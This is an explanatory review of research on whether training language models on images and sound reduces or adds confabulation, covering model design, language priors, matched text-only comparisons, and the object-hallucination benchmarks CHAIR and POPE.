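# Does multimodal training reduce confabulation or add new forms of it?

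## What confabulation means in a model that sees and hears

Confabulation means a fluent, confident statement that neither the input nor the facts support. Most researchers call it hallucination and use that word in the names of their tests. "Confident" here describes the wording, not the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. A large language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and computing again. Nothing in this procedure checks the result against the world, and language models regularly state false things in the same assured prose as true ones.

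Many current models are multimodal, meaning they take images, sound or video as well as text. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Some researchers hoped that the extra input would reduce confabulation, because it ties words to the things they describe. But a model that describes images can also describe them wrongly, an error that a text-only model cannot make.

### From pixels to words

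Most vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder is a neural network that divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows. Engineers have usually trained it beforehand to match pictures with captions. The connector, a much smaller network, converts those vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a SigLIP-2 encoder, a two-layer connector that merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one "visual token", and the language model Qwen3. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the visual vectors enter the language model's context like the vector of any other token. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Many models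 for sound have the same design, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder.

Training goes in stages. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual order: engineers train the encoder, align the connector with a finished language model, tune the combined system on instructions, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, spell out the two middle stages. During alignment the encoder and the language model stay fixed while the connector learns from captioned pictures, with prompts such as "Describe this image". Then comes visual instruction tuning, which means training on questions and answers about images. This stage adjusts the connector and the language model together (some builders adjust the encoder too, as *V-GIFT* (2026) notes). The training penalty, or loss, is the average over the $T$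 tokens $a_t$ of a reference answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \text{question}, \text{image})$$

The formula rewards a high probability for the reference answer, regardless of how the model arrives at it. A model that guesses "refrigerator" from the word "kitchen" gets the same penalty as one that identifies it from the pixels, if both give the word the same probability.

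The alternative is to train one network on text and images together from the start, which is called native or early-fusion training. Some native models have no separate encoder. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compared models of similar size with and without one, all trained from scratch, and found that those without it consistently performed better. The point at which images are introduced also seems to matter. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford took language models trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text alone and gave each the same further training on an even mix of text and images. The longer the text-only phase, the smaller the share of attention (the weight a network gives to each part of its input) that fell on the image. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and conclude that such models rely on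 what they learned from text. Their evidence comes from internal activity and scores on visual tests, so it makes it plausible that models trained on images later confabulate more, but they did not measure confabulation directly.

Training a model on images from the start doesn't guarantee that it will use them. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small encoder-free models from scratch and repeatedly measured the loss with the real image and with a plain grey one. On pictures of documents, one model's loss fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (units of natural logarithm) over the run, but substituting the grey image never raised it by more than 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from learning to predict the text without using the image. When the same model was given a pretrained encoder, the substitution raised the loss by 0.82 nats. Larger public encoder-free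 models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, do rely heavily on how the image is arranged, so the weakness is probably limited to an early phase of training.

### Three ways to be wrong about a kitchen

A user shows a model a photograph of a kitchen with a table, some chairs and no refrigerator, and asks how cold a refrigerator should be. The model answers 15 degrees Celsius. This is a false statement about the world (the usual advice is around 4 degrees), and it is unrelated to the photograph.

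The user then asks what stands against the back wall, and the model names a refrigerator, though the photograph shows none. Researchers call this kind of error object hallucination, which means mentioning or affirming an object that is not in the image. Most kitchens have a refrigerator, so the user can catch the mistake only by checking the photograph, not by consulting an encyclopaedia.

Suppose the user forgets to attach the photograph but still asks for a description, and the model describes blue cabinets and a gas stove. This is a missing-image answer, a description of a picture that nobody supplied. An answer is grounded only when it depends on the input actually given and is supported by it, so this one is confabulation even if it happens to match the photograph on the user's phone. The right response is abstention, which here means saying that no image has arrived.

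A text-only model that receives no claims about images can make only the error about the refrigerator's temperature. If a user tells it that a photograph is attached, it may well describe one, so the missing-image error depends more on a false premise than on an image encoder. The three errors need separate counts because multimodal training could reduce the number of wrong temperatures while making the model report refrigerators against back walls where there are none, and a single hallucination rate would hide both changes.

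### What the model expects before the picture arrives

A likely cause of the invented refrigerator is a learned prior, which is an expectation about what is usually the case, acquired in training from text or images. A language prior is the part that comes from text, and it shows in how the model would answer given only the words. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* that language models learn a good deal of visual knowledge without images, for instance that chickens have two legs and that the US flag has 13 stripes. They add that both late- and early-fusion models may inherit such expectations, since both train on large amounts of text.

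Priors are useful. Someone who bets on a refrigerator in an unseen kitchen will usually win. The trouble starts when the picture disagrees. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, give the example of a beach photograph in which women play soccer and men play volleyball. Asked to fill the gap in "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may put "volleyball", which is what the sentence alone suggests. Their score for the strength of the prior compares two probabilities that the model computes without the image:

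$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\text{text-only guess})}{P(\text{text-only guess}) + P(\text{correct word})}$$

Across 2,839 such items and five models, a higher score went with more wrong completions in every model.

Fang and colleagues also looked at cases where a model kept its wrong text-only guess after seeing the image, and asked it direct questions about the picture. In these cases, one model, Gemma 3 4B, correctly confirmed what was in the image (soccer, in the beach example) 92.9% of the time, but correctly rejected the misleading alternative (volleyball) only 16.1% of the time. They conclude that a prior can override visual evidence that the model has correctly recognised. A general tendency to answer "yes" would produce much the same pattern, because the correct answer was "yes" to the confirming questions and "no" to the rejecting ones. But that tendency can't be the whole explanation,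 because the same model rejected the misleading alternative 59.8% of the time in cases where it had used the image to correct its guess.

### How far the picture moved the answer

One way to separate the prior from the picture is to compute the probability of the same answer twice, with the image and without it, and subtract:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{image}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

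Subtracting the answer's log probability without the image from its log probability with the image gives what statisticians call pointwise mutual information. A positive value means the image made the answer more likely, a negative value means it made the answer less likely, and zero means the answer was equally likely from the words alone. *MASS* (2025) explains that the subtraction is needed because a model can give a high probability to a phrase that was frequent in training, even if it doesn't fit the image.

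By Bayes' rule it also equals $\log p(\text{image} \mid \text{question}, \text{answer}) - \log p(\text{image} \mid \text{question})$, or how much better one could have predicted the image by knowing the answer. For a perfectly consistent reasoner with an accurate view of the world, a large value would be real evidence for the answer, but trained networks are not guaranteed to be consistent or accurate. $\Delta$ uses the model's own probabilities, so any mistake the encoder or the language model makes in reading the image affects its value.

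Suppose, using invented figures for the kitchen, that the words alone give "refrigerator" a probability of 0.90 and the photograph raises it to 0.92. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.02, and the false answer comes almost entirely from the prior. If the photograph raises "kitchen island" from 0.05 to 0.60, because a long table resembles one, $\Delta$ is about 2.5, but the answer is still false. "Table", which is true, might go from 0.40 to 0.99, giving a $\Delta$ of only 0.9. So $\Delta$ measures sensitivity to the image rather than correctness, and a false answer can score higher than a true one.

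Real measurements show the same pattern. Lee and Hwang kept the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl" and changed only the picture. The difference, averaged per token, was 0.923 with the matching photograph. It fell to 0.409 with a picture of a cat of another colour, still positive although part of the sentence was now false, and to −0.520 with a picture of a dog.

Researchers also have to decide what "without the image" means, since something has to fill the image's place in a vision-language model's input. Lee and Hwang use a blurred copy of the picture, while Ge and colleagues use a uniform grey image. Because no model's training data includes uniform grey images, Ge and colleagues repeated their measurement with an unrelated picture of the same type and got 0.89 nats, compared with 0.82 for grey. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*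 (2025) adds up the differences over the tokens instead of averaging them, so its totals depend on the number of tokens and are not comparable with Lee and Hwang's results.

### The case for perception, and an early doubt

The hope that perception would help has serious advocates, although the best known were writing about meaning rather than confabulation. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and argue that a system with access to form alone cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns from statistical patterns to imitate one of the correspondents. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to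 say because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller allow that a learner given text together with grounding data, such as photographs, could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend, but photographs with no link to the text would not be enough.

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) are more hopeful in *Experience Grounds Language*. They sort the experience a learner can draw on into five widening "World Scopes": a curated corpus, the internet, perception, physical action and social life. "Language learning needs perception," they write, and one of their reasons helps explain false statements. People rarely write down what everybody can see, so text gives a skewed sample of the world (reporting bias). A learner with many hours of video should suffer less from this bias. They count a learner as reaching the perception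 level only if it needs perception to succeed at its task. By that standard, a model is still a text model if its answers barely change when a grey rectangle replaces the picture.

Neither paper argues that this would reduce confabulation, and a speaker who understands a word can still say false things with it. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker intends with the truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. Much confabulation also concerns dates, citations and quotations, which photographs rarely show. If images reduce errors about the world, they are most likely to do so for visible facts such as size, colour and position. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, rejects the approach of adding images or video without changing how models learn. He argues that a community's public standards for using language correctly are what ground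 it. If he is right, more pictures won't by themselves teach a model when it is entitled to assert something.

*Hello, Multimodal Hallucinations*, an essay by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, says the two had often heard at conferences the theory that grounding would make models truthful. Davis tested it on GPT-4V, the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to accept images, with a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen. The model described the room correctly in general terms, including the blue cabinets, but made mistakes when the questions became more specific. It counted two partly visible chairs and three drawers, where the essay counts three chairs and six drawers. Under further questioning it described a freestanding island in the middle of the floor and, in another answer, a refrigerator, neither of which was there. Marcus and Davis concluded that the newer systems get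 lost in correlations between words and pixels, much as the older ones did in correlations between words.

One photograph is enough to refute the claim that images eliminate confabulation. It was not the only such error, since OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* says that blind and low-vision people who tested the model on pictures from their phones also reported hallucinations. But the essay doesn't show whether images make confabulation rarer, because all the mistakes in it are about the picture and nobody questioned a text-only counterpart of GPT-4V. We also can't tell whether the refrigerator came from a prior about kitchens or from a misreading of the pixels.

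### What would settle it

The decisive test of how multimodal training affects false statements about the world would compare two versions of the same base model, one with multimodal training and one without. This is simple in principle, since both versions can be asked the same text-only questions and their false answers counted. The test doesn't work for false statements about a picture, because the text-only version can't take pictures as input. Multimodal training adds all of those errors, so the useful comparisons are between different ways of training.

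Even the text-only comparison can mislead, because multimodal training adds captions, questions and answers along with the images, and this new text can change a model on its own. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that adding captioned images to a fixed amount of ordinary text slightly lowered scores on language tests, and it attributes most of the drop to the style of the captions.

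Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *More Than Seeing* by training two models from scratch at each of six sizes, on identical text in identical order. One model also received the images that belonged to the text, and the other received blank padding of the same length. On pure text, the two models' losses differed by 0.006% on average, and their overall scores on 15 language tests stayed close. Training with images did improve spatial reasoning tested in words alone, where the largest model scored 44.25% when trained with images and 39.87% when trained without them. This suggests that models learn something from images about where things are and can use it in text, roughly as the argument from visible facts would predict. Two of the 15 language tests check factual recall, but none measures how often a model asserts a falsehood when it could have abstained, so evidence on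 truthfulness has to come from the one controlled before-and-after comparison that measured it.

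## Text-only truthfulness before and after training on images

In *Sight Beyond Text*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained six language models on images, then used text-only questions to test whether they had become more truthful. The models had 3 or 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. LLaMA, LLaMA2 and the smaller OpenLLaMA-3B were base models, which only continue text. The other three were versions of these that already followed instructions. Vicuna is LLaMA further trained on 125,000 conversations, LLaMA2-chat is LLaMA2 further trained on more than a million human annotations, and OpenAlpaca-3B comes from OpenLLaMA.

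The team followed the recipe of LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. They aligned the connector using 595,000 captioned pictures and used 80,000 of LLaVA's examples for visual instruction tuning. These examples are conversations about a picture, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions.

They tuned the language models in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction, $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Before testing, the team removed the encoder and the connector, so each tuned model took the same text as its original and differed only in its weights.

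### Gains for some models, losses for others

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. One asks what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. (They pass through the body. They don't grow in the stomach.) A model that learned from human writing has met both answers many times. The measure called mc2 takes a list of true and false answers to each question and computes how much of the model's probability falls on the true ones:

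$$\text{mc2} = \frac{\sum_{a\ \text{true}} p(a \mid \text{question})}{\sum_{a\ \text{true}} p(a \mid \text{question}) + \sum_{a\ \text{false}} p(a \mid \text{question})}$$

The score is the average over all questions. The model writes nothing during this test, so mc2 doesn't show directly how often it would state the misconception in a conversation. The mc2 scores that Tu and colleagues report, in per cent, are:

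| Model | Before | After full tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 34.1 | 35.8 | not reported |
| Vicuna 7B | 47.0 | 35.8 | not reported |
| LLaMA2 7B | 38.9 | 40.2 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA2-chat 7B | 44.6 | 41.0 | 44.6 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 34.6 | 32.9 | 35.6 |
| OpenAlpaca 3B | 34.2 | 34.2 | 38.0 |

The paper's best-known result is LLaMA2's rise of 7.1 points with LoRA, which took it past LLaMA2-chat, a model trained on a million annotations. But Vicuna lost 11.2 points under full tuning and LLaMA2-chat lost 3.6. On average, LoRA raised scores by about 3 points across its four models, and full tuning lowered them by about 2 across all six. Many of the individual changes are too small to mean much, because the sampling error of a right-or-wrong score near 30% on 817 questions is about 1.6 points. Tu and colleagues summarise their findings as an improvement in truthfulness. They grant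 that the method does little for models that already follow instructions, but this understates the fully tuned Vicuna's loss.

In the table, full tuning erased most or all of the lead that instruction-tuned models had over their base models, a pattern the summary leaves out. Vicuna started 12.9 points above LLaMA, the model it came from, and the two had identical scores after full tuning. LLaMA2-chat's lead over LLaMA2 fell from 5.7 points to 0.8. When the models wrote their own answers, LLaMA and Vicuna also finished almost level, at 29.4% and 29.3%. Full tuning seems to have replaced whatever the earlier instruction training had taught these models about misconceptions with LLaVA's way of answering. That helps a model that starts below LLaVA's level and harms one that starts above it.

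Full tuning also damaged other text skills. LLaMA's score fell from 75.1% to 47.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, where guessing gives 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and university subjects, it fell from 36.8% to 27.7%, where guessing gives 25%. On grade-school arithmetic problems, it fell from 8.0% to 0.9%. LoRA did much less damage, lowering scores by an average of 0.17 points across five such tests.

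### The same words without the pictures

To separate the effect of the images from that of the new text, Tu and colleagues repeated the tuning without the images. The models tuned on text alone did nearly as well as those tuned on both. Adding images raised scores by about 2.5 points on average, across three model variants and three measures drawn from TruthfulQA and from Ethics, a test of moral judgement. The average doesn't show how much of that gain was on TruthfulQA. The team stress that the gain from images was consistent, and it may well be real, but most of the improvement came from the text.

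This fits how LLaVA's training text was made. GPT-4 wrote the examples from captions and lists of object positions, without the photographs. Tuning on them teaches a small model to answer like a much stronger one, and it was LLaMA2's first instruction training. Vicuna had already learned from many conversations with ChatGPT, so it had less to gain.

The type of text also mattered. When Tu and colleagues tuned LLaMA2 and LLaMA2-chat on 20,000 examples of a single type, descriptions and reasoning questions improved TruthfulQA scores more than conversations did, while conversations improved Ethics scores more. They suggest that the instructions are of high quality because they describe real scenes. That could be true, but testing it would require comparing LLaVA's text with equally careful text on non-visual subjects, which the experiment didn't do.

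A later result from Lee and Hwang supports the same conclusion. They used their measure of the image's contribution to an answer, described in the previous section, to concentrate training on the examples where the image matters most. LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 45.86% on TruthfulQA with ordinary tuning and 46.01% with this method, while ShareGPT4V 7B went from 46.53% to 46.42%. If depending on images made a model more truthful in text, both scores should have risen noticeably.

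Truthfulness in text also did not carry over to pictures. The LoRA-tuned LLaMA2 that gained most on TruthfulQA scored between 50% and 51%, about chance, on POPE, a balanced yes/no test of which objects a picture contains.

### A misconception is not a forgotten fact

TruthfulQA covers false statements that many people believe and have written down. A model invents a citation or gives a wrong date of birth because it lacks the fact, or can't retrieve it, and writes something plausible, not because it is repeating a popular error. A model can therefore improve on TruthfulQA by learning to avoid popular misconceptions without knowing anything more about the world. The fully tuned LLaMA comes close to an example, since its TruthfulQA score rose by 1.7 points while its exam score dropped almost to chance.

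So the question about text-only errors also requires tests of recall. Later research mostly found that text-only performance fell when developers added images to a finished language model. *Wings* (2024) calls this problem text-only forgetting and proposes extra network modules to prevent it. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) reports that the language models Llama3 and Mistral became less accurate on most language tests after visual instruction tuning, with the largest drops in arithmetic and science questions. Restoring the original language weights in the tuned models sharply reduced their accuracy on images, so the changes that weakened their language skills also helped them process images.

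In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) trained about 300 models, varying when they introduced image data and how much they used. In their main models, which had 1.4 billion parameters, up to four passes through the visual instruction data raised image scores and lowered text scores. Further passes lowered both. Adding a small share of captioned pictures late in pretraining slightly improved text skills, but a large share harmed them. They fixed the total number of training tokens in that experiment, so adding pictures meant using less text, which probably caused some of the harm.

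Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, found a far larger loss. They gave LLaVA-1.5 7B and Vicuna 1.5, the language model inside it, the same text-only multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from ARC, a set of school science questions. Vicuna answered 53.9% correctly and LLaVA 39.8%. LLaVA was also more overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 42 percentage points, against 20 for Vicuna. Other measures of confidence gave smaller gaps, but LLaVA's was larger each time. This combination of more wrong answers and greater certainty makes confabulation dangerous. The size of the loss may depend on the test conditions, though, since Tu and colleagues' fully tuned Vicuna, an earlier version, lost only 3.2 points on MMLU.

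A model that scores lower may still know the facts. Kim and colleagues built a small module that turns a question's text into a substitute for the missing image vectors, and trained it on 2,000 exam questions without changing LLaVA's own weights. LLaVA's accuracy rose to 62.2%, above Vicuna's. Two thousand questions are too few to teach a model much about dozens of school subjects, so LLaVA must have kept a good deal of knowledge that it failed to use. Part of the gain probably came from practice with the exam format, which might have helped Vicuna too.

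### Better use of the same knowledge

The most careful comparison of matched pairs concerns the difference between having knowledge and using it. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tested seven vision-language models and the language models they came from. Each model read a text description of a scene and answered yes/no questions that required knowing, for instance, that a dog is a mammal. An answer counted only if the model also answered four variants correctly in which another category replaced the right one, so a model could not succeed by always saying yes.

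The image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test contained no images. The exception was LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna, the same family in which Kim and colleagues found the big loss. Qin and colleagues then asked the models direct questions of the form "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" and found most pairs about equal. They also compared how the two models in each pair arrange categories internally, and the correlations were all 0.95 or higher. They conclude that image training left the models' knowledge unchanged and improved their use of it in a task.

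Qin and colleagues checked whether the image-trained models did well because the test questions, which come from a well-known set about photographs, were in their training data. When the scene descriptions were removed, most of the models did little better than chance. But visual instruction tuning also gives a model plenty of practice at answering questions about scenes, which might help with a scene described in words even if the pictures contributed nothing. Tu and colleagues' control, which uses the same training text without its images, would separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of this practice. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) also compares models with the language models inside them, though on facts about things shown in photographs.

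### Training on text and images from the start

Forgetting happens partly because of the order of training, since training a finished language model on new material can overwrite what it learned before. Training on everything together might avoid this. The largest matched comparison with published scores seems to be in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team pretrained a text-only model and a model for text, images, sound and video, both with 30 billion parameters, on the same text and with the same training schedule. The text-only model scored 81.24% on MMLU and the multimodal model 81.69%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, they scored 61.81% and 61.57%. The only sizeable difference among the knowledge tests was on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the multimodal model led by 40.14% to 38.24%. The team report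 no loss of language ability and no measurable gain.

Exams give a model a list of answers to choose from, which it usually lacks when it confabulates. The open questions in Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, are closer to that situation. The study trained every model on 250 billion tokens of text, and some also on up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. The table shows the percentage of the largest models' answers that exactly matched the reference on TriviaQA (quiz questions) and NaturalQuestions (questions people typed into Google).

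| Multimodal tokens added | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 56.11 | 22.74 |
| 25 billion | 57.92 | 23.49 |
| 50 billion | 57.50 | 21.44 |
| 75 billion | 57.92 | 23.63 |

All three multimodal models are slightly ahead on TriviaQA, but scores also fluctuate during training. The model trained on 25 billion multimodal tokens scored 55.97%, 54.44% and 57.92% at its last three checkpoints. Multimodal training may improve accuracy by one or two points, but these figures can't establish that.

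These results make a large benefit for factual recall unlikely, at least at this scale. The multimodal models used up to 30% more computation to get even the small benefit. Wu and colleagues estimate from their fitted curves that a model with the largest share of multimodal data needs about 17% more total computation to predict text as well as a text-only model.

When multimodal pretraining does harm text performance, captions are again the most likely cause. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with an equal amount of other material. Adding raw video without any words made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary web text than the text-only model, while adding captioned pictures gave the worst result of all the mixtures. On a second body of text, less like the training data, every mixture did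 a little worse than text alone. These results measure how well a model predicts text, so they are only indirect evidence about truthfulness.

In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 100 million words, including any captions, and tested their grammar. Multimodal training lowered accuracy by about 3.8 points compared with text-only training. They also ran a control that most such work lacks, training a model on the same words in the same batches but without the images. It scored 5.7 points below the text-only model, so the images can't have caused the drop, and if anything they reduced it. The loss came instead from the words that accompany images, which Tu and colleagues, using the same kind of control, had found to be the main source of a gain in truthfulness.

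### Many forms of the same question

In one recent case, training on several kinds of input clearly improved the recall of facts in text. In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about invented authors, so that nothing in its earlier training could help. They presented each question as text, as synthetic speech and as an image of the printed words, always with the same written answer. They then tested the model on reworded questions in text. The average overlap with the correct answers was 42.3% after training on text alone and 57.5% after training on all three forms, with extra weight on whichever form was hardest for the model.

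Their explanation is that a training example teaches two things at once, a link between the question's content and the answer and a link between the surface form of the question and the answer. Only the link to content fully survives rewording. Under simplifying assumptions (chiefly that training changes the weights only a little), they derive how much of the learning carries over to a reworded question:

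$$\nu = 1 - \frac{1-\rho}{1+\Pi}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of the surface cues that survive the rewording. $\Pi$ measures how hard it is to fit all the forms through surface cues alone, and adding another form never lowers it. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and $\Pi$ rises from 1 to 3, the part that carries over rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

The pictures show only the words of the questions, so none of this requires the model to see anything of the world. Plain paraphrases of the questions gave 54.6%, nearly as much as speech and pictures did, and the combination gave 73.9%. In one example, the models were asked what an invented author's parents did for a living. The model trained on paraphrases alone answered "hairdresser" and "lawyer", while the multimodal one correctly answered "real estate agent" and "doctor". The first answer was a confabulation, which varied training removed in this case. It is an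 open question whether something similar happens when a model is trained on an article and a photograph that show the same fact.

### The largest models

No public comparison of this kind appears to exist for the frontier models that most people use. The available results come from pairs of models that may differ in more than their exposure to images. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists exam results for GPT-4 with and without vision. Both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam for American lawyers. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, the version with vision scored 163 out of 170 and the version without it scored 157. But the version with vision also received the images that accompanied the questions, so its higher score may only reflect its ability to see them.

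In the journal version of *Sight Beyond Text*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4V-turbo beat the text-only GPT-4-turbo by about 1.6% on truthfulness and ethics. The newer open model LLaMA3 gained 0.6% on average from visual instruction tuning, far less than LLaMA2's 7.1 points. OpenAI hasn't published how its two models' training differed, so the 1.6% difference could have many causes.

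*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares a large multimodal model with its text-only counterpart and reports that the multimodal model scored 0.1 to 1 point lower on four knowledge exams. The comparison is not controlled, because both models are finished products and the multimodal one went through its own reinforcement learning. Cost is one obstacle to a controlled comparison. Xu and colleagues found it too expensive to repeat even their 30-billion-parameter comparison at a range of model sizes.

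## Objects that are not in the picture

Researchers mostly use two tests to measure how often models hallucinate objects. CHAIR counts the invented objects in a model's free-form captions. POPE, mentioned in the previous section, consists of yes/no questions about single objects.

### Counting inventions in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR for the captioning models of the time, small networks that wrote one sentence per picture. They used MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked 80 kinds of object, from people and dogs to ovens. A program searches each caption for words that name one of the 80 kinds ("player" counts as "person") and looks up whether that object is in the photograph. It counts as present if the annotators outlined it or if people mentioned it when describing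 the picture. This gives one rate per object and one per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a kitchen shows only a table, chairs and a bowl, and a model describes it three times:

| Caption (made up for this example) | Objects mentioned | Invented |
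|---|---|---|
| A table with chairs around it. | 2 | 0 |
| A kitchen with a table, a chair and a refrigerator. | 3 | 1 |
| A bowl on a table, with an oven, a microwave and a refrigerator behind it. | 5 | 3 |

The model mentioned ten objects and invented four of them, so the per-object rate is 40%. Two of the three captions contain an invention, so the per-caption rate is 67%, and it would still be 67% if the third caption had only one invention. A model that always wrote "A room" would never invent anything, which is why *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects present that the caption mentions. CHAIR would not count an invented kitchen island, because islands are not among the 80 kinds of object it covers.

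Rohrbach and colleagues found in 2018 that between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the model. The most common invention in nearly every model was a dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "on top of". To find out why, they trained two further models, one that predicted the next word of a caption without the picture and one that listed objects from the picture alone. In one example, a captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. The text-only model's top prediction was also "fork", while the picture-only model listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Across variants of one captioning model, those that invented more objects tended to make mistakes more like the text-only model's. Rewarding a model called TopDown for resembling human captions raised its resemblance score, but also raised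 its share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Captioning models built on large language models at first invented objects more often than older models. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA for "a short caption", and 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object, against 13.0% for OSCAR, an older and smaller model. When they asked for "a brief description" instead, LLaVA's rate rose to 62.7%. Its average text also grew from 64 to 91 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Length can't be the whole reason, though, because the share of mentioned objects that were invented also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%. Models may name the obvious objects first and then add ones that are likely to be there. Even in the one-sentence captions of 2018, invented objects tended to come towards the end.

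This sensitivity to wording makes CHAIR scores from different years hard to compare. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) computes them on detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, and a rate on such descriptions means something quite different from a rate on single sentences.

### Asking about absent objects

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid this problem. They took 500 MSCOCO photographs and wrote six questions for each, of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version picks them at random, so a question about a kitchen might concern a zebra. The popular version uses the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection, such as a person. The adversarial version uses the absent objects that most often occur with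 those in the photograph, so the question for a kitchen with a table and chairs could well be about a refrigerator.

The adversarial version is the hardest because a model that ignored the picture's details and answered from the type of scene would get the zebra right but the refrigerator wrong. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, answered 88.7% of questions correctly in the random version, 81.4% in the popular one and 74.4% in the adversarial one.

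Other models said "yes" to almost everything. MultiModal-GPT did so for every question in two of the versions. Half the questions have the answer "yes", so its accuracy was 50%, the same as a coin's. But the main score that Li and colleagues report is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that it affirms):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

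A model that always answers "yes" on POPE gets an F1 score of 67%. LLaVA scored 67.0% on the adversarial version, where it answered "yes" 99.1% of the time. Any POPE score should therefore be reported with the share of "yes" answers.

A model's yes/no answers about objects could also be unrelated to what it writes in captions. Li and colleagues checked this with two models that did answer "no" fairly often. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects and mentioned only five of them in its captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them.

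### Scores of newer models

Models have improved a good deal since then. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested 17 open models in *RePOPE*, and the best, Ovis2-8B, reached 88.6% in the adversarial version. Some of the remaining errors were mistakes in the answer key. Two people rechecked all 500 photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were debatable. For instance, the original annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were debatable, usually because an annotator had overlooked a person in the background or a sliver of carrot in a salad.

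With the labels corrected and the debatable questions removed, InternVL2.5-78B scored highest on the adversarial version, at 93.9%. The corrections also changed the ranking by average F1, where InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth.

Some newer models also still tend to answer "yes" when asked whether an absent object is in the picture. On the corrected adversarial questions, InternVL2.5-78B said "yes" for about 6% of the absent objects. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, a smaller model from the same family and generation, said "yes" for 31% of them and for 99.7% of the objects that were present. A low rate in one newer model therefore doesn't show that newer models in general have stopped inventing objects.

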